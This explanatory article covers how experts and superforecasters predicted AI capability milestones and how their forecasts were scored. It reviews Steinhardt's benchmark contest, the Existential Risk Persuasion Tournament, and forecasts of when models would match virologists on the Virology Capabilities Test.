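# Expert and superforecaster predictions of dangerous AI capabilities, and how accurate they proved

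## What a capability forecast states and how it is scored

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Researchers collect forecasts for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses or writing software that breaks into other people's computers. Developers and governments that want safeguards ready before an ability arrives need to estimate when it will arrive, because safeguards take time to build. If the predicted date is too late, people can use the ability before the safeguards are ready. If it is too early, developers and governments spend money on safeguards, and perhaps hold back useful models, for a danger that does not yet exist.

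A milestone forecast predicts when AI will reach a given marker, usually a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, defined by a test or study result, at which researchers think the risk of serious harm rises. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that two people who accept the same forecast can still choose to act differently.

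### Experts and superforecasters

Most studies put their questions to two groups. One is domain experts, who have professional knowledge of a subject such as virology, cyber security or machine learning. A question about AI help in virology requires knowing both which steps of an experiment defeat a beginner and what next year's models will be able to do. A virologist knows the first and a machine-learning researcher has some idea of the second, but few people know both. Researchers choose experts for their knowledge, judged by publications, citations or employer, and not for the accuracy of their past predictions.

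Superforecasters are people selected for accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. The label goes back to a programme run by IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, in which five university teams competed to predict world events from 2011 to 2015. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for more than 500 events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how the project took the top 2% of its forecasters at the end of each year and put them in teams together. Their scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had mostly been lucky. This is the main reason to think the selection identifies skill. Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of this work, also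 selects superforecasters from people who do very well on its public forecasting site.

The record behind the label "superforecaster" is narrower than the word suggests. A typical question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. The answer came within months, and any careful newspaper reader could catch up on the subject. The volunteers could also revise their forecasts as news came in. Mellers and colleagues found that frequent revision predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour they measured. Respondents can't do this in a survey that collects one answer about AI and checks it three years later.

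Superforecasters can bring a method to an unfamiliar subject. Dan Mayland describes his in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of these studies. He examines the question word by word and checks that the historical figure supplied with it measures the same thing as the outcome will. Then he looks for past cases of similar change. Before settling on a number, he imagines that his forecast was wrong and asks himself why. This method doesn't require knowing how a language model works, and it may be a poor substitute for that knowledge when the past cases are a bad guide.

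### Four things a forecast can be about

If researchers have a written test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, they could ask forecasters what percentage of the questions the best model will answer correctly by the end of 2027, or when a model will first outscore the average specialist. They could also ask about uplift, which is how much more people can do with access to an AI model than without it. For that they would need a trial in which some novices have a model and others have only the ordinary internet, and forecasters would predict how many more of the first group will complete a laboratory task. Or they could ask about harm itself, such as whether an outbreak that investigators trace to AI-assisted work will kill at least 100 people by 2030.

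These are easy to confuse, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another.

When progress is fast, a forecaster can be badly wrong about next year's score but only slightly wrong about when a model passes the threshold. If the best score rises forty points a year, a forecaster whose predicted curve is ten points too low will be three months late on the date. If it rises five points a year, the same error will make the date two years late.

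A model's test score does not determine its uplift, because uplift also depends on the person using the model. On the test, a specialist has already put the problem into words. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense, and carry it out by hand. Uplift is also a difference between two groups, so a model with a high score can still show little uplift, either because the unaided group did well or because neither group made progress. A model that scores below specialists could still help beginners a good deal, since they start at such a low level.

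Harm also requires a person who intends it, the materials, and a failure by everyone whose job is to stop it. If a forecast of high uplift leads a developer to add safeguards that work, the harm does not occur, but the forecast of uplift was still correct. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies" in forecasting the most extreme risks. Rare harms well short of extinction present the same problem, because there are likely to be too few events to check forecasts against. Researchers therefore score forecasters mostly on tests and trials that stand in for the harm, but the scores do not measure how well those tests and trials represent it.

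Sarma and colleagues draw a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when widely available products use it, and when it measurably affects society. In their example, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures for dangerous capabilities on when the capability first exists, since it can matter before it is widely used.

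### Dates, medians and groups

A single date is a poor forecast because it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution over dates includes this by giving the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a common format in which forecasters give the probability that the event happens before some distant year and then, assuming it does, the dates by which they think it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened.

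This layout is easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a threshold is crossed before 2100 and, if it is, a 25% chance that this happens by 2029, 50% by 2032 and 75% by 2040. The probability of a crossing by 2032 is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, although a reader could easily take 2032 as the year with even odds. The probability reaches 50% only around 2034, assuming it is spread evenly between 2032 and 2040. The early dates probably matter more to someone planning safeguards. This forecaster puts the chance of a crossing by 2029 at 0.9 × 0.25, or about 22%, which may be enough to justify starting work.

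"Median" has two meanings, and reports do not always distinguish them. A person's median is the value they think is equally likely to be exceeded or not, while a group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The phrase "the median expert expects 2032" usually combines the two, meaning that each expert gave a personal median and 2032 was the middle one. This does not mean that the experts as a group think a crossing before 2032 has an even chance. Similarly, if a quarter of them name 2028 or earlier, that share is not a 25% probability of a crossing by 2028.

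With two forecasters the trouble is plain. One expects the crossing around 2030 and the other around 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years. The middle of their answers is 2035, a year that both of them consider very unlikely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, deal with this by averaging the individual distributions into a pooled one and splitting its variance into two parts:

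total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between their central estimates

For the pair above, the variance is 4 + 25 = 29, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 years. Disagreement between the two forecasters accounts for 25 of the 29, and their individual uncertainty accounts for the other 4. The group's median doesn't show how large either is.

A pooled distribution represents a group's beliefs well, but Murphy and colleagues caution that it may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They note that a simple median does quite well across many settings. The Good Judgment Project had more success with a formula that gave extra weight to people with better records and could push the combined probability towards 0 or 1, reasoning that each member holds only part of the evidence.

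### Resolution

A forecast can be scored only once it resolves, meaning that an observed outcome settles the question under rules fixed beforehand. For AI tests, those rules have to cover more cases than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues asked for the highest accuracy that any model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The question normally resolves to the figure Epoch reports. If Epoch changes the problems, other than by adding a new and harder tier, the organisers pay for a run on the original set. If there is evidence that models trained on the problems and gained substantially from it, the organisers may adjust the result or throw it out. If no credible figure is available, at least three outside specialists help to decide.

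Rules of this kind can affect a forecast more than anything about AI does. One question Mayland discusses in the interview is whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. The institute that awards the prize requires two years to pass after a solution appears in print, so Mayland, forecasting in 2025, put the chance for 2027 close to zero. That number does not reflect his opinion of AI's mathematical ability in 2027.

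When a question is loosely worded, forecasters interpret it differently, so little can be learned from their disagreement. Murphy and colleagues dropped one question about the use of AI in school lessons from their analysis because so many respondents had misunderstood it.

### Scoring a probability

The standard score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

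Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a model will cross some threshold by the end of the year, and another gives 25%. If a model crosses it, the first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. If no model does, they score 0.0025 and 0.0625. The lower forecast therefore scores 0.34 worse if the event happens and only 0.06 better if it doesn't. This asymmetry is reasonable because a 5% forecast claims that the event will rarely happen. The two forecasts have the same average score when the true chance is 15%, halfway between them. Below that, the 5% forecast scores better on average.

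A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Scores with this property are called proper, and Murphy and colleagues tie prizes to them for that reason.

Published Brier scores come in two versions, which can confuse comparisons. Some authors add up the squared errors for every possible answer, both "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a two-way question. Mellers and colleagues define the score this way, then give an example in which a forecaster puts a 60% chance on Syria's president staying in office, and he stays. They print a score of 0.16, which counts only one of the two squared errors, but their formula gives 0.32.

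### Scoring a quantity

Test scores call for something else, since the answer is a number. Here researchers commonly ask for quantiles: a value that the forecaster thinks has a 25% chance of being too high, say, along with a middle value and one with a 75% chance of being too high. The quantile score, or pinball score, grades each of them. For a quantile at level t, with a forecast value v and an outcome y, the penalty is

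t × (y − v) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − t) × (v − y) if it is below.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the best model's score on a test, giving 40, 50 and 65 as the 25%, 50% and 75% points, and the model scores 80. The penalties for the three points are 0.25 × 40 = 10, 0.5 × 30 = 15 and 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, which total 36.25. A more cautious forecaster who gave the same two lower figures but 85 as the top one would have a total penalty of 10 + 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 26.25. But if the model had scored 45, the cautious forecaster's penalty would have been higher, at 13.75 compared with 8.75 for the first.

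The penalty for each unit of error at the 75% point is three times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below. This weighting makes the score proper, because a forecaster who chose that point well should see outcomes above it only one time in four.

This score is hard to apply to forecasts of dates, because a threshold that no model has yet crossed has no date to use as y. Researchers can convert the forecast into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model will cross the threshold by the end of 2026, and use the Brier score. Even so, an early tally of crossings includes only thresholds that models have already crossed, so it overrepresents those crossed sooner than people expected.

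### Calibration, and what one miss can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Calibration is measured over many forecasts and is only one part of accuracy. If one in ten capability thresholds is crossed in a typical year, a person who answers 10% to every question will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone work out which threshold will be crossed next.

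Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single miss cannot show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 5% chance, about one in twenty happens. Across twenty independent questions, all at 5%, the chance that at least one event occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Four or more occurrences would be evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster would see that many less than 2% of the time.

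A single outcome still provides some evidence. If the event happens, it favours the forecaster who gave it a 25% chance over the one who gave it 5% by a ratio of five to one. That is a fair reason to give the first forecaster more weight next time, but it doesn't prove that they are better.

The arithmetic for twenty questions assumed that they were independent, but questions about AI seldom are. Scores on mathematics, coding and biology tests all tend to rise when models in general improve faster than people expected, so someone who underestimated the general pace will miss on all of them. Four such misses may come from a single mistake. To distinguish this from a habit of giving probabilities that are too low, forecasters need to be scored on questions from different years, or on subjects where scores do not rise together.

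## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, scored by 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning research group at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI systems would score on four tests over the next four years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger tournament, which asked about two of the same tests. By 2025 many of these forecasts could be compared with the results. The tests covered general abilities such as mathematics and exam knowledge, and none measured an ability that would be dangerous in itself.

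### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's group had recently released one of the tests, MATH, which consists of mathematics competition problems without multiple-choice options. The best model in 2021 got 6.9% of the problems right, and at least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Another test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tests measured how well models recognise what happens in videos and how well they classify images altered to fool them.

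The 60 to 70 forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. For each test, they gave a probability distribution for the best score that any system would achieve by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The prize pool for each test was $5,000 over the four years, or about $20 per person per question.

For MATH, the crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt thought these were bold, and wrote at the time that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. On the day the first forecasts resolved, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It scored 50.3%, close to the crowd's forecast for 2025.

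The crowd's forecast was also too low on MMLU, at 57.1% when the best model scored 67.5%. It was nearly right on video, where the crowd predicted 73.0% and the best result was 75.3%. It was too high on the altered images, at 70.4% against a best result of 66.6%. The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the crowd's 90% confidence intervals. If the four tests were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more such intervals about 5% of the time.

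If Google had published Minerva a day later, the MATH score for June 2022 would have been much lower and the crowd's forecast would have looked better. But the crowd forecast only 21% for June 2023, so the error would have appeared in that forecast instead.

A better excuse is that Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some could not express how unsure they were. The pay was also low. Steinhardt could check both explanations because he had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They could enter any distribution, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score.

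### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged other machine-learning researchers to record their own predictions, and he recorded his. He explained his reasoning, which came from a one-hour exercise with his research group, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that pace would bring them to 85.1% by June 2023. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after an early jump, so the group assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. They also listed improvements that nobody had yet tried on top of Minerva, and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%. Steinhardt's final median was about a point below the 74% that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was predicting. Hypermind's median was 64.1%.

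The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The unadjusted trend would have been more than 15 points too high.

On MMLU the Hypermind forecasters made an error that they could have avoided with a short calculation. The best overall score in July 2022 was 67.5%, by a model called Chinchilla. But Minerva scored 75% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Taking the better model for each group of subjects would therefore add

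(75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind's median for a year later was 72.5%, which is lower than what the two existing models could already do between them. Steinhardt pointed this out at the time and predicted about 83%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his distribution and far outside Hypermind's.

The resolution rules mattered in this round too. Soon after the forecasts resolved, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. This would not have counted, because the question was about models without a calculator, so a forecaster who expected that result would have been wrong on the question despite being right about what AI systems could do. A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that a model with a calculator could solve some problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

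Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, with Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two tests and Steinhardt was judging his own work. The tournament had also asked only about scores in 2024 and 2030, so its forecasts couldn't yet be checked against outcomes. Steinhardt instead compared them with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024.

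Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. That description fits the first round better than the second, and even in the first round, the evidence about experts came from informal conversations and Steinhardt's own surprise. A year later, Steinhardt looked at experts who had written down numbers and had a small incentive to be accurate, and found that they did fairly well.

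### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, all either superforecasters or domain experts. They mainly forecast the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100 from AI, engineered or natural disease, nuclear war and other causes. The organisers also asked many questions that would resolve within a few years, to learn whether people who were good at the short-run questions held different views on the long-run ones.

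Participants first forecast alone, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

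Paying forecasters for accuracy is simple when a question resolves in two years, but questions about 2100 resolve too late for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the organisers instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and who also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers treated skill at predicting other people's answers as a possible early sign of reliability on distant questions, but it will take decades to find out whether it is one.

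The debates changed few minds. The median expert ended with a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. According to *The extinction tournament*, an outside account, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good answers, but they did not converge. The format may have been part of the reason. One participant recalled that teammates' feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls, because he had never seen people change their views much in comment threads.

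The experts were an unusual sample. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, but the applicants were all people willing to spend months on a forecasting tournament. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that community has long been concerned about risks from AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The AI experts who remained may have followed the field's progress more closely than a typical machine-learning researcher, so their scores are a poor guide to how the whole profession would have done.

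Google's Minerva model appeared during the tournament and influenced the forecasts. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, two years ahead, at about the time that Minerva reached 50.3%. By the final stage they had raised their forecasts a good deal. The experts' forecasts were higher from the start, though Steinhardt notes that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest in his explanation and took the MATH result as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

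### What the participants had expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

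| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants gave distributions over scores, and a distribution gives almost no probability to any exact score. A figure such as 9.3% therefore makes sense only as the probability of a score at least as high as the one that occurred or, for the Olympiad, of a gold medal at least as early, so a figure under 50% does not necessarily mean that the participants failed to foresee the result. The other numbers for MATH fit this reading. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a probability of 21.4% corresponds to a score between the two.

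On this reading, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would often have low numbers in the table. One result in ten would land in the region they gave a 10% chance, and one in four in the region they gave 25%. Over many questions, their probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100% and would average 50%. The benchmark for the averages of 9.7% and 24.6% is therefore 50%, and an average well below it means that results were usually higher, or earlier, than the forecaster expected.

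The Olympiad question needs separate treatment because forecasters were asked for the year AI would win gold, so it could be scored by 2025 only if AI had won by then. Otherwise it would still be open and would not be in the table. Even a good forecaster will tend to have given a low probability on a question that is counted only when the event comes early. The three test-score questions do not have this problem, since they resolved on a fixed date whatever happened. On those three alone, the superforecasters average 12.2% and the experts 30%.

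Luck could explain some of this. If the three tests were independent, the chance that a calibrated forecaster's three probabilities add up to s or less, where s is no more than 1, would be

s³ / 6

If the three questions were independent, the chance of a result this low by luck would be about 0.8% for the superforecasters (s = 0.366) and about 12% for the experts (s = 0.899). But scores on AI tests tend to rise together. If the three moved together completely, they would amount to a single question, and the chances would equal the averages, 12% and 30%. The chance for the superforecasters is therefore between about 0.8% and 12%, which is a fair reason to think they underestimated AI progress. The experts' result is also somewhat low, but a calibrated group could easily have produced it.

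Other forecasts also suggest that the tournament's participants expected too little. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that their forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was "already inaccurate" when the post appeared. That forecast must have been too low, since the record can only rise. The amount of computing a dollar could buy was also outside their 90% range.

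However, older forecasts about AI do not all err in the same direction. A study of AI questions on Metaculus, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions. That analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. The large underestimates in Steinhardt's contest and the XPT were about how well language models would do at mathematics, exams and reading, during a few years when those models improved very quickly.

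Scores on MATH reached in one year a level that paid forecasters had expected to take four, so a safeguards plan based on their central forecast would have been three years late. In 2022, this gave planners reason to suspect that scores on tests of laboratory knowledge or hacking could also rise faster than forecast, since both require technical reading and multi-step reasoning. But a high score in competition mathematics did not show whether a model could identify why a virus culture had failed, or whether a beginner could use its advice. Even if every participant had answered all four AI questions in the table perfectly, no one could have predicted a particular weapon or attack from those answers.

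### The rest of the 38 questions

The other resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and further indicators of AI progress. Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

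The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

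The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the full report on the scoring, describes this as overall parity. Because the 38 questions covered a mix of subjects, that result is of limited use for deciding whom to ask about AI. An earlier post on the tournament, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, had already warned of limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects. It also found that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else.

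Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change from the last known figure and to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecast of no change is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have failed badly on MATH, where the best score rose by about 19 points between June 2022 and June 2023 alone. The rules' good average is therefore no reason to forecast no change for AI.

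The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule. Medians help because individual errors in opposite directions cancel. They help much less when most people err in the same direction, as the superforecasters did on the AI tests.

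The organisers hoped the short-run scores would help settle the disagreement about the long run. If the most accurate participants had also been the most or least worried about extinction, that would have been some reason to trust their view. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts' smaller errors in forecasting AI test results therefore do not support their 6% estimate of the chance of extinction over the superforecasters' 1%.

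The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

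## The virology troubleshooting threshold, forecast for after 2030 and crossed in 2025

The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 covered mathematics, exam knowledge and reading, while later forecasts covered abilities closer to serious harm. One of these abilities is working out why an experiment with a virus has failed, which the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. Most of the experts and superforecasters who predicted when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the test chose a date after 2030, but OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, already did.

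### What the test covers

Virologists leave much of what they know unwritten. When an experiment fails, they show the result to colleagues and ask what to try next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes an attempt to write questions that measure whether a model could give this advice in a colleague's place, which exam questions about published facts do not measure.

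Sixty-eight virologists sent in more than 500 questions drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and dropped those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The full set covers methods that people could use for good or harm, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general laboratory biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

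Each question describes a scenario and then lists four to ten statements. Under the scoring rule in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so random guessing would succeed at most about 6% of the time.

Thirty-six virologists answered questions in their self-declared specialities and averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short summary of the results, notes that they could use the internet. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and when SecureBio compared it with each virologist on that person's own questions, it outscored 34 of the 36 (94%).

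An average of 22.1% does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology. Suppose that every question had six statements, and that a person judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right would be

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23

A model that was right about 87% of individual statements would answer 0.87⁶, or about 43%, of the questions correctly. On these assumptions, scoring twice as high as the experts corresponds to being only nine percentage points more accurate on individual statements. That advantage is less dramatic than the difference in headline scores, but it is still useful to someone who needs every part of the advice to be right.

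What the scores mean also depends on the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected, and suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model gives answers a panel of virologists would agree on, but weaker evidence that those answers would work in the laboratory, since nobody ran the experiments to check. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

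o3 was not the first model to beat the typical expert. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the virologists, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75%. Google had released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Models had therefore been ahead of the median virologist for over a year before the test came out and anyone could show it.

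### The forecasts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about AI and the risk of epidemics for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, calls it the largest survey yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of bioweapons. The experts came from highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of them said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most of the rest had expertise only in biosecurity. Of all 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate.

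Participants predicted the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change in each of thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a stated capability, and predicted when models would reach those capabilities. One of these capabilities was strong performance on long written questions about creating a biological threat. Another was the VCT threshold, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines as outperforming the best of five teams of virologists.

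The median respondent expected models to cross the VCT threshold after 2030. OpenAI's o3 crossed it in April 2025, after participants had answered and more than five and a half years ahead of the median forecast. Across the capabilities, most experts gave dates between 2030 and 2040. Both experts and superforecasters expected particular capabilities to take until 2030, but models reached some of them within months.

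The gap in years makes the forecasts look worse than they may have been. These dates were personal medians, and someone who names 2031 as the even-odds year can still think that 2025 is possible. Take a forecaster at the start of 2025 who believes that the threshold, while uncrossed, has the same chance of being crossed in every year. If the median is six years away, the yearly chance is

1 − 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 11%

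An event with an 11% chance is not astonishing when it happens, but safeguards planned for the median date would still have come more than five years late. For a forecaster whose median was fifteen years away, the same calculation gives a chance of under 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also thought models had likely already met the threshold for long written questions. The same general improvement in language models probably produced both early crossings, so they are not independent forecasting errors.

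### How researchers established the crossing

SecureBio's 36 virologists had worked alone, so their scores could not show how well teams would do. After the survey singled out the VCT scenario as one that would substantially raise the risk, Williams and colleagues ran a separate exercise with SecureBio to measure human performance on the test for comparison with the model. o3 matched the top-performing group.

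Because of this order of events, participants had to predict both how quickly models would improve and how well the best team would do. SecureBio, which wrote the test, had expected experts to do better than they did. If participants expected the same, part of their error came from overestimating virologists, not from misjudging AI.

Matching the best team is harder than beating a typical virologist. Team members can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, as virologists do when they take a failed experiment to colleagues, and the best of five teams will usually be better than an average one. The individual comparison therefore could not show that o3 had crossed the threshold, however many of the 36 virologists it beat. Two of them outscored o3 even though it had matched the best team, but they answered questions only in their own specialities, and the highest of 36 scores will usually include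 some good luck.

A model available during the survey may already have been able to match the best team of virologists. o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024, outscored 32 of the 36 individual virologists (89%). That is close to o3's 34, but it does not show how o1 would have compared with the best team. The Forecasting Research Institute places the first crossings "in the months after they were surveyed", and the measured result is for o3. If o1 could also have matched the team, participants were giving dates after 2030 for something that had already happened. Gemini 1.5 Pro had certainly passed the easier threshold, the median virologist, long before the survey, but participants could not have learned this from any published VCT score.

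The wording of the threshold leaves a smaller doubt. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes it as matching a top team, while the chart of the forecasts refers to outperforming one. On a strict reading, a model that only draws level has not crossed it. Later scores make this unimportant for judging the forecasts:

| Model | When tested or released | VCT score |
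|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol did too. If o3 matched the best team, models that score eight to fourteen points higher than o3 very probably surpassed that team, more than four years before the end of 2030.

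Astra's score was the highest SecureBio had observed, and it excludes questions the model refused to answer. In OpenAI's own run, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. In July 2026 SecureBio released a revised 279-question version of the test, on which Astra scored 57.7%, almost exactly the same as on the original.

### What the experts thought a crossing would mean

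The median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if a model had matched the top team on the VCT by early 2026. The increases were similar for several other capabilities, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, an annual risk of 1.5% would add up to about 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline rate. The forecast covers any human-caused epidemic of this size, whether or not AI plays a part.

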